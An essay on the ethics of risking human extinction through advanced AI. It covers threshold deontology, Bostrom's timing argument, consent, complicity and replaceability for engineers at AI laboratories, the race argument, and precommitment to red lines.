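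Huemer thinks a rule that only limits the chance of killing any particular innocent person leads to absurd results. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier in a just war can end the war in either of two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids him to shoot the man but allows him to fire the missile, because each of the ten million inhabitants has only a 10% chance of being killed, even though the missile is certain to kill a million of them.

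The dispute over whether to count risk by person or by act matters less for AI than for courts or driving. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone imposes a 10% chance of death on each person alive, so it breaks a 5% limit either way. Risks also still build up under counting by person when the same people bear them each time. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer in ordinary life, but every release of a dangerous model would be one. Two releases that each had a 4% chance of killing everyone would together expose each person to a 7.84% chance of death, which is over the limit.

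### Constraints that give way

Huemer's solution is to give up absolutism. A moderate deontologist can say that killing is much worse than failing to save, but not infinitely worse, and can then multiply the weight of a killing by its probability. This is a form of threshold deontology, because enough good can outweigh the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a constraint against killing one innocent person unless doing so would save 1,000 or more.

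Suppose, very generously, that success with AI would save everyone now alive from a death they would otherwise suffer. If killing one person is as bad as failing to save 1,000, then a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is as bad as failing to save 820 billion, which is 100 times the number who could be saved. The highest acceptable risk is one divided by the weight given to killing relative to failing to save, or 0.1% in this case.

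| Failures to save that one killing equals | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anything short of 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The right weight is a matter of judgement, and there are reasons to put it lower for AI than for the surgeon. Many deontologists think it is worse to kill someone deliberately than to cause a death as an unwanted side effect. This is the usual explanation of why a pilot may bomb a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten their government. Nobody at an AI laboratory intends to kill anyone. But unintended deaths still matter morally, which is why drunk driving is wrong even though the driver doesn't mean to hurt anyone.

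It is also unclear what counts as a catastrophe. Threshold deontologists usually have in mind an emergency, such as a bomb that will destroy a city unless one person is tortured. People have always died of old age, and most don't think of it as an emergency that suspends the rules, though one could reply that they have merely got used to it.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson begins with a right not to be put in danger by other people, because he thinks it is a mistake to take rules for known outcomes and stretch them to cover uncertain ones. He then asks what could override that right. Total benefits that exceed total risks are not enough, since a factory could then poison its neighbours whenever the rest of the country gained enough. But we can't require every risk to benefit the person who bears it, because that would forbid a stranger from driving across town, which does nothing for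 the people he passes.

People can exchange risks. We put up with each other's cars, or you live near the factory that makes my medicine and I live near the one that makes your paint. Hansson concludes that you may put a person at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves that person better off. He added "equitable" to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

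Hansson's rule permits ordinary driving and forbids what the man with the revolver does, which a simple limit on probability could not do. To justify a 10% risk of extinction under the rule, a laboratory would have to show that the farmer in Kenya can expect to gain more than she stands to lose, and that her share is fair. Medical cures might well reach her eventually. But the laboratory's founders stand to make billions, while she owns no shares and faces the same chance of dying. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open how to measure a person's advantage when the possible loss is her life.

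### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström begins by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and hardly anyone would need a theory to reach that answer.

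Häggström compares the taxi driver's case with Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5, which had not yet been made when Häggström wrote in August 2025. He thinks Altman is obliged to be even more careful than the driver, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the AI risk, the stakes are far greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers.

He seems right about the missing estimate and the missing permission, but greater stakes can count for taking a risk as well as against it. A passenger with 40 years left would give up 146 days of life expectancy to save five minutes, so refusing is easy. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death on the way to hospital, jumping the bridge might be sensible. The analogy works best against people who want to build AI quickly for convenience or profit, and less well against people who think building it quickly will save lives.

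OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no global catastrophe followed. This doesn't settle whether the release was justified. In Hansson's example, an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced although it has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Even if the bridge holds, she was wrong to take that chance. A release that goes well is still some evidence that the risk was lower than the pessimists thought, but only weak evidence if they thought the risk was 1%.

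Häggström does not claim that every risk of extinction is forbidden. He points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but he won't prohibit the risk on that ground alone. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to paradoxes that decision theorists have not resolved.

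Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect us from other threats. Häggström warns against applying this figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well above 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

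William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, holds roughly the same view. His *Principles for the AGI Race* includes the rule that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He wants developers to examine the harms as rigorously as the benefits and to have independent people check the result. A benefit 1.1 times the harm would not be enough, since the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. A benefit ten times the harm might be enough if the developers were confident that their estimates were off by less than a factor of ten.

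If a benefit must be ten times the expected loss of life, a 10% risk of extinction would need a benefit worth 8.2 billion lives, the number of people now alive. Saunders also ranks types of evidence, from mathematical proof at the top down to "vibes". He thinks it is unacceptable to rely on a patch that stops one dangerous behaviour when nobody understands what caused it, because the system may have many similar faults.

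Saunders and Häggström both discuss the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders could accept the test because he thinks calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, though he says a one in a thousand chance would probably have been too high. Häggström is less impressed by the calculations, and quotes the physicists' report, which found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". If he is right, even the standard example of a well-checked gamble was less well checked than people remember. An AI company would struggle to check its own risks as well, because nobody has a theory of large models as good as 1940s nuclear physics.

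### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a lot to persuade people that AI could end in disaster, so it was surprising that he later made the most developed argument for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could plausibly cure most of what kills them. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, presumably because a person who declines to play stays healthy. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die within months without an operation, but who may die during it.

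In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence at once, with a chance *r* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning that *r* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit on *r* would be 33%.

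The 97% is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a recommendation. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, so his later models give less weight to years in the distant future. They also allow safety to improve with time, so the question becomes how long to wait. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. Never launching is best only when the risk is extreme and hardly falling.

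He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so in many scenarios it is best to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. If people could slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting would do much less harm, and a delay of up to 50 years might make sense.

The argument has force. People who call for a pause often speak as though it would harm no one, but it might delay a cure for a child with leukaemia. Still, the argument supports less haste than one might expect. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. At today's death rate, a year's delay would add at most 62 million deaths, assuming superintelligence would have prevented them all. So by a simple count of deaths, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage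 point, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

Bostrom's models make waiting look more harmful than this because they assume that one person in 40 dies each year. That would be 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The assumption is a reasonable simplification over a lifetime, but it overstates the harm of a short delay.

His calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as he acknowledges. Including them could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom once estimated that 10 million billion people might live on Earth in the future, and Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of losing them amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Compared with a loss that large, a few years' delay hardly matters. Häggström thinks the people alive now are reason enough for caution, even without counting future generations.

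In his reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people don't value their lives in the way the model assumes. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. People may also care about their grandchildren, or about there being a future at all. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic worried that people would use a technically correct calculation with little relevance to policy to support a vague feeling that faster is better. Bostrom answered that he would not call the paper's moral stance the correct one, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

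### Nobody asked the patients

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a laboratory that launched superintelligence at a 10% risk would impose that risk on everyone, including people who felt well and people who had said no. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls the omission "shockingly elitist".

One defence is that universal consent is impossible. Hansson points out that if everyone had a veto, you could stop me driving and I could stop you heating your house with coal. Häggström agrees that individual vetoes would have prevented most of the technological progress that made us rich, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Saunders wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least to involve people with no money or power at stake.

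Speed is hard to defend by appealing to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they thought it through, because they would probably disagree with one another. As Bostrom says, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. Suppose success would add 20 years to anyone's life. By life expectancy alone, someone of 80 with eight years left gains from the gamble if the risk of death is below 71%, while someone of 20 with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. People of the same age might well also differ in how much they dislike gambling with their lives.

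A majority vote is not quite consent either. If each of us has a right not to have strangers gamble with our lives, it's unclear how five billion people could waive it on behalf of the other three billion. Most of us accept that governments may approve nuclear power stations and airports over the objections of people who live nearby, if the procedure was fair, but the danger from an airport is small and the neighbours can move.

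The best reply on Bostrom's side may be that the dying never agreed to wait for superintelligence either. Someone who only counts harms will see no difference between the dying and the people superintelligence might harm, and will treat consent mainly as evidence of what people want. Common-sense morality does distinguish them, because it treats harming as worse than failing to help. An engineer who declines to build superintelligence doesn't harm a cancer patient it might have cured, just as someone who decides not to study medicine doesn't harm the patients they might have treated. But one who helps build it, however small their part, is helping to endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

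The distinction between harming people and failing to rescue them does less to justify a government ban on the work, because a ban stops other people from attempting a rescue. Stopping a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer is much closer to harming the swimmer than staying on the beach is. But if the lifeguard could reach the swimmer only by driving a truck through a crowd, he shouldn't do it, and the police would be right to stop him. By ordinary standards, then, the delay argument gives people a strong reason to want superintelligence soon and to work hard on making it safe, but it doesn't permit a company to take a 10% risk of killing everyone.

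## Is it wrong to take part if someone else would do the work?

At a frontier AI laboratory, the chief executive and the board decide whether to take a risk with everyone's lives. An engineer who thinks they are wrong can reason that if she turned the job down, the company would hire someone else to do much the same work. If that is a good excuse, a company could do something terribly wrong even though almost none of its employees had done anything wrong.

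The standard philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George and the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will push the research harder.

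Utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total welfare, implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right, and he certainly did not think it was obvious. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and that utilitarianism cannot account for it.

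Course notes from Pomona College (2021) explain the idea through what Williams called projects and commitments. A father is committed to looking after his own son, even if other children need him more. Similarly, George may be committed to having no part in chemical weapons, and it doesn't help him to hear that fewer will exist if he joins in.

Owen's job is easier to defend than George's because chemical weapons are meant to kill people, while nobody at an AI laboratory wants a disaster. But George knows that his rival is keener than he is, and Owen has no idea who would get the job instead of him.

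### Bandits, beans and side effects

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noticed that if the excuse is good enough for a weapons chemist, it seems to be good enough for a hired killer too, since somebody will always be willing to do that job. But Glover was defending consequentialism, and a consequentialist can't object to an act that really changes nothing.

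Glover began with acts that make only a tiny difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl. A week later they want to do it again, but their consciences trouble them. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice losing one, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which is one lunch.

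An engineer who says that her contribution to a model is too small to matter is making the bandits' mistake. Glover allowed an exception for cases with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where a single vote can leave the result unchanged. An AI catastrophe also either happens or doesn't, but nobody knows how much progress it would take to cause one, so each bit of progress may add a little to the chance.

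The argument that someone else will do the work is harder to answer. A bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans in the bowls, unless the gang recruits a replacement. Glover advised looking for side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful work, and his refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to deceive people every day, and he may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of his life.

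Some side effects are self-reinforcing, as in a run on a currency, where each sale gives others a reason to sell. A famous researcher who refused to work on AI might start something like that, though a junior engineer probably wouldn't. Glover accepted that side effects will sometimes be too weak to count against the job, for example when an obscure scientist has a large family to feed and no other prospects, which is roughly George's situation.

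George could still refuse on what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover thought this gave too much weight to keeping one's hands clean. He also suspected it appeals to us because we confuse judging people with judging acts. We admire someone who can't bring himself to make weapons, but his admirable character can still lead him to the wrong decision.

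This criticism is strongest when refusing makes things worse, as it does in George's case. If his replacement would do exactly as much harm as he would, George's refusal would leave the victims no worse off, and it is hard to see why it would be selfish.

### Complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that one contributes to but that others mainly commit. A getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery even if the gang had another driver ready.

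The Supreme Court of Alabama faced a similar question in 1894. A judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law had set off to kill a man, and that a relative had telegraphed the man a warning. Tally wired the telegraph operator not to let the man get away, and the warning didn't reach the man in time. Nobody could prove that a timely warning would have saved him. The court still held that Tally was an accomplice, because it was enough that he had helped deprive the man of a single chance of life.

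One reason to think people are complicit even when someone else would do the work is that otherwise there would often be nobody to blame for the harm. Suppose ten qualified people would accept a job that does serious harm. Whoever takes it can point to the other nine, and if that excuse works for one of them, it works for all of them. It also seems odd that another person's willingness to do wrong should give me permission to do it first. Even 80,000 Hours, whose advice is mostly about consequences, says there is a strong common-sense case for not doing work you believe would be harmful, even if it would get done either way.

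But people can be complicit only in something wrong, so if Ruth is right that her company is doing more good than harm and treating people fairly, she isn't complicit. Complicity also comes in degrees. Someone who runs the training of a dangerous model contributes far more to the model than someone who cooks lunch for the staff. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing the model helps the company, but also makes its product less dangerous.

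Complicity doesn't always settle what to do, either. Suppose an army orders a captain to lead an unjustified raid in which a handful of villagers will die, and he knows that his replacement would kill hundreds. Perhaps he should lead it. But if he were ordered to massacre a thousand people, he couldn't justify doing so by saying that his deputy would kill the same thousand and also break someone's finger. A moderate deontologist can accept both verdicts, because on that view replaceability is one reason among others, and it outweighs the wrong of taking part only if the replacement would be much worse.

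On this view, a person who takes a harmful job to keep out someone worse still has obligations as a result. The captain should report the order and press for rules that would stop his reckless colleague from commanding a raid. Similarly, an AI engineer might be obliged to support regulation that would bind her own employer, even if it lowered the value of her shares.

### The calculation

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you refused. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a doctor called Sophie who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If the charity would otherwise hire someone who saves nine, Sophie saves one additional life a week by taking the job.

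MacAskill, who helped to found 80,000 Hours, also subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway. If Sophie turned down a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer would take it and the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide. So her working there doesn't make the people the company harms any worse off, and they may be better off if she gives much of her salary to good causes. He doesn't extend this defence to hit men or concentration camp guards, because he thinks the other moral reasons against those jobs are much stronger.

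At an AI laboratory, the change in the chance of a catastrophe when one person joins is

(1 − *r*)*a* − *s*

where *a* is the risk that the person's work adds by advancing capabilities, *r* is the share of that risk that would have arisen anyway, and *s* is the risk that their safety work removes. A positive result means that joining makes a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose an engineer's work adds 4 in a billion to the risk and their safety research removes 0.5 in a billion. If 75% of the added risk would have arisen anyway, joining raises the risk by 0.25 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.5 in a billion, or about 4 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive. If 90% would have arisen anyway, joining lowers the risk by 0.1 in a billion and prevents about one expected death.

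| Share of the added risk that would have arisen anyway (*r*) | Change in risk, per billion | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +3.5 | 29 more |
| 50% | +1.5 | 12 more |
| 75% | +0.5 | 4 more |
| 87.5% | 0 | no change |
| 90% | −0.1 | 1 fewer |
| 100% | −0.5 | 4 fewer |

These inputs are invented, and the real ones could be thousands of times larger. Multiplying *a* and *s* by 1,000 would multiply the deaths by 1,000 but would not change the break-even point, *r* = 1 − *s*/*a*. So the engineer has to know whether her replaceability is above or below 87.5%, and nobody can measure it, because that would require comparing two copies of the company, one with her and one without.

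The evidence is limited and points both ways. 80,000 Hours argues that if a company offers you a job, it probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, so taking a harmful job may add to the harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case a new recruit may not be taking anyone else's place. 80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Safety teams may be different. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join one, reports that far more people want these jobs than the laboratories can hire, though the next best candidate may or may not be much worse.

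The formula can also mislead, because it treats *s* as safety work that nobody else would have done. A person who thinks someone else would have done her capabilities work should ask whether the same is true of her safety work. If the same share of both would have happened anyway, the change in risk is (1 − *r*)(*a* − *s*), which is positive whenever *a* is bigger than *s*, unless she is completely replaceable. In the example with *r* at 90%, joining would then cause about 3 expected deaths instead of saving one life. Joining helps in this example only if she would bring a concern for safety that her replacement would lack.

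George's older colleague makes the stronger claim that the replacement would do more harm than George. If George added 4 in a billion and his rival would have added 5, *r* would be 125%, and George would reduce the risk by joining even if he did no safety work. People who worry about AI may be right that the next applicant worries less, but an unusually talented engineer who worries could still speed up AI development more than a careless one of average ability.

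The formula also compares joining only with doing nothing. If the engineer could instead lower the risk by 0.3 in a billion at a nonprofit or a government institute, that would save about two and a half lives, which is better than joining even with *r* at 90%.

### The race argument

According to the race argument, a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful companies will otherwise build it first. This is George's dilemma applied to a whole company, which, like George, has a keener rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the competition between laboratories, calls the argument "benevolent preemption" and attributes it to Dario Amodei, among others. According to the paper, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to have the most leverage over the industry's safety standards.

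The argument works only if someone else is about to build the dangerous system anyway. The careful company must also really be more careful, and stay that way under pressure. It must be able to use its position to improve safety, whether by finishing first, setting an example or persuading governments. And its arrival must not speed everyone else up so much that the benefit disappears.

Suppose a careless company working alone would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone. A careful company, which could do it with a 10% chance, joins the race and is equally likely to win. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises each one's risk by half, to 30% for the careless company and 15% for the careful one, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the careful company has made things worse by joining. Joining reduces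 the overall risk only if hurrying raises each company's risk by less than a third.

Nobody knows how much the companies speed each other up. 80,000 Hours suggests that progress at one could push others to race, or help them through leaks and shared ideas. It also notes that the companies compete for the same computing power, staff and investment, so some of what one company gains may come from its rivals. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its engineers and much of its computing capacity would presumably go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

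Anthropic's rivals seem to have imitated its responsible scaling policy, which is some evidence that a careful company can set an example. But 80,000 Hours warns that all these companies face the same huge commercial pressure to build powerful AI quickly, which makes them behave more alike. A careful company may therefore become less careful as the race goes on.

A company that believed the race argument would welcome rules that slowed everyone down, itself included, because they would remove its reason for racing. It would use any lead to work on safety, and it would stop if its rivals stopped. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that a country has no urgent need to race if other countries aren't planning to build artificial general intelligence quickly. A company that kept going at full speed after its rivals had credibly agreed to stop would need a different justification.

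#### A reason that sustains itself

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) objects to a similar argument in a different setting. It imagines companies that build digital copies of human brains and mistreat them for fear of falling behind less scrupulous rivals. It says this reasoning has "a perversely self-fulfilling character" because the companies create the competition they fear by all acting on that fear, which would have little basis if none of them did.

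The same seems true of dangerous AI. Each company can say that the others would build it anyway, just as each of ten applicants for a harmful job can say that another would take it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that the argument for strengthening your own laboratory because it is the responsible one can't hold for every laboratory. If the staff of three laboratories each believe theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong.

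A defender can reply that no company controls what the others do. Glover made this point about nuclear weapons. A country that asks only what would happen if everyone disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed. Similarly, a laboratory that dropped out because the world would be safer if they all did might just leave the others to continue the work. This is a good reply to someone who wants one company to stop alone, but it is not an objection to a binding agreement. If anything, it is a reason for the companies to make one.

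The argument is also dangerous because it sets no limit on the risk. However reckless a company becomes, it can use the argument to justify racing as long as it thinks its rivals are a little worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mostly about governments, warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which would make it harder to check whether the rivals really are worse.

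### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on joining a frontier laboratory as "it's complicated". Its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, says that a job at one of these companies will be the best thing some readers can do, while other jobs there might be extremely harmful.

80,000 Hours has grown warier of jobs at frontier AI companies. In the original 2023 version of its advice, it thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It said that for people early in their careers, gaining skills and contacts mattered more than the direct effect of their work. The revision expresses concern about OpenAI's conduct and cites the departure of senior safety staff who reportedly hadn't received the computing power the company had publicly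 promised them.

The 2024 guide also suggests which work has a large *a*. According to the guide, training bigger models on more data does most to bring dangerous AI closer, while refining finished models or building applications on them does less. That advice may be out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Much of the progress since then has come from the kind of training that made o1 possible, which companies do after the initial training on large amounts of text.

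80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that *a* is negative, meaning that faster progress makes us safer. If researchers slowed down while the world kept building more powerful computers, progress might be more sudden when it resumed, and people would have less time to adapt. OpenAI has made an argument like this. 80,000 Hours thinks Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermines the argument in OpenAI's case, because more computing power would make the jump in progress bigger. This doesn't refute the general argument, though.

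80,000 Hours' 2023 guide left open whether a job that advances AI might be wrong even if it did more good than harm. The organisation said it was hugely uncertain about the ethics and guessed that it was right to recommend such jobs sometimes. It has since started to address people who already work at AI labs. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells them that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon", and gives the example of OpenAI staff whose objections to the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments.

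### Eleven experts

80,000 Hours based its original advice partly on a survey. It asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers without names in *Anonymous advice*. Because it had chosen people with a range of views, counting the answers is a poor way to measure opinion in the field, but the answers do show what people in it disagree about.

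One expert answered that capabilities work mainly hastened the destruction of everything, which outweighed benefits such as influence over colleagues. Another wouldn't accept publishing advances or doing anything else that drew more people into the field, but would accept a job at a company that kept its research secret and didn't push the limits of what AI can do.

Others thought one person's effect was small. One expert pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1 in 6,000. The expert expected the safety benefits of having worried people throughout the field to be much larger.

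Glover's example of the bandits is a reason not to find that fraction reassuring. If the whole field's work added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 82 million expected deaths, an equal share for each of 6,000 people would be nearly 14,000 expected deaths. The argument therefore depends on the safety benefits being large, and the small size of the fraction does little to support it.

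It may also be wrong to credit each person with an equal share of the progress. Another expert replied, in effect, that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. If so, replaceability is a weaker excuse for the brilliant recruits whom laboratories most want than for average ones.

One expert suggested that a capabilities job at a major laboratory could be worthwhile if you made the laboratories trust one another more, for instance by honestly lowering by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. This proposal answers the race argument directly, since distrust helps keep the race going, but it still depends on a number that nobody can measure.

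### Could joining do net harm?

People who are worried about AI have also argued about this at length online, and some of them tell any engineer who asks for advice not to join a laboratory. They say that laboratories mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on course to control it. They think safety staff don't change this, because most of that staff's work either makes the next model more useful or gives the company an excuse to build it.

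Their opponents call this fatalism. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the laboratories will learn to make superintelligence safe. Raising that to 20.01% would be an extraordinary thing for one researcher to achieve in a career. It isn't an absurd hope, because a thousand researchers who each added that much would raise the chance to 30%.

The critics answer with their own calculation. Suppose that researchers at nonprofits, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving the problem independently, and that either group's success would be enough. The extra 0.01 points at the laboratory matter only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. But the new recruit may also speed up AI and leave the nonprofits less time. A fall in the nonprofits' chance of success matters only if the laboratories fail, which happens 80% of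 the time. A fall of 0.0025 points would therefore lower the overall chance by 0.002 points and cancel the benefit.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that outsiders have an 80% chance of success. If their chance were 20%, the recruit would have to reduce it by 0.01 points, rather than 0.0025, before joining did net harm. The laboratories' own chance matters much less. If it were 1% instead of 20%, and the outsiders' chance were still 80%, the break-even reduction would fall only from 0.0025 points to about 0.002, though it would then be harder to believe that one recruit could add 0.01 points to the laboratories' chance.

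The two sides disagree mainly about who is likely to solve the problem. Those who favour joining tend to think that making superintelligence safe will look much like ordinary machine learning, which people do best with the newest models and plenty of computing power. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as both ordinary engineering and a real advance in control. The critics doubt that methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, and they expect laboratories to sideline researchers whose findings threaten the next launch.

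They also disagree about whether outsiders can succeed without help from inside. A solution is useless if the company that builds superintelligence ignores it, which is a reason to want people there who understand the research and can apply it. The critics think that a laboratory's ordinary engineers could follow a good published method, but that there isn't enough time to write one.

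## Why would someone who weighs consequences still adopt a red line?

Most of the numbers in these calculations are guesses, and the people guessing often have a fortune and several friendships at stake. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to settle some questions in advance. She can refuse an act every time without thinking it wrong in itself, if a fixed rule would go wrong less often, or less badly, than her own judgement.

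Suppose Ruth has taken the job and can sometimes leave a worrying test result out of a safety report. In ten of 1,000 such cases, leaving it out would be for the best, perhaps because the details would help terrorists. She spots nine of those ten. But her colleagues want to launch and her shares are about to vest, so she also wrongly convinces herself to leave it out in 99 of the other 990. She leaves the result out 108 times and is right nine times, or one time in twelve. A rule against ever leaving out such a result would do better, unless a justified omission does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

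The calculation changes if the act is often right. If leaving the result out were best on 500 of the 1,000 occasions, and Ruth made mistakes at the same rates, she would be right 450 times and wrong 50 times, and the rule would be bad. So the argument supports red lines around acts that are hardly ever justified but tempting to justify, such as deceiving the public about a danger. It gives weaker support to a red line against working on AI at all, because people who weigh consequences disagree about how often that work does good.

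### Tying your own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver clinic where patients being treated for cocaine addiction could leave a letter confessing to it, which the clinic would post if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the board that could take away his licence. By writing it while he was thinking clearly, he gave himself a strong reason not to give in later. Schelling also noticed that zero cigarettes is an easier limit to keep than a small ration, since a smoker with a ration can always argue about the next one.

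He did not assume that the earlier decision is always better. A pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, then begs for it when the pain starts. It isn't obvious which request the doctor should obey. An engineer with two years at a laboratory is under more pressure than she was as an applicant, but she also knows more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades warning that AI could kill everyone. In "Ethical Injunctions" (2008), he recommended rules against doing certain things even when you have concluded that they are right. A person who concludes that she should murder an innocent friend for the greater good is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. Yudkowsky also thought people tend to err towards taking power, because evolution favoured those who sincerely believed that everyone would benefit if they did.

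This reasoning is harder to defend when applied to AI because the stakes are so high. If breaking a rule might save the world, the benefit could easily be more than 11 times the usual harm. But an employee can make that argument to herself on all 108 occasions, including the 99 when she is wrong, and a wrong decision about a dangerous model could also do enormous harm.

### How an interest changes what people see

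Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for about $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement.

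When people knew their roles before they read the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the drivers'. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Everyone had the same facts and was paid to guess accurately, so much of the bias seems to have come from how they read the file once they knew their side.

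Owen would therefore do better to write down his red lines before he accepts the job than after his first year, when he will read every incident report as an employee. The experiment suggests that wanting to be accurate isn't enough to make someone accurate. But it lasted hours rather than years and involved little money, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be at a laboratory.

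### Values people refuse to trade

Some people don't need a precommitment, because they already treat a value as beyond price. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such values in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) by asking people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a small boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator for deciding slowly, even if he saved the boy. When he instead had to choose between two dying boys, they thought better of him for deciding slowly.

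Offering people money to compromise such a value can backfire. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza for *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). About 46% thought it was never permissible to give up any of the land, whatever the benefit. Adding money to a proposed peace deal made these settlers angrier about it.

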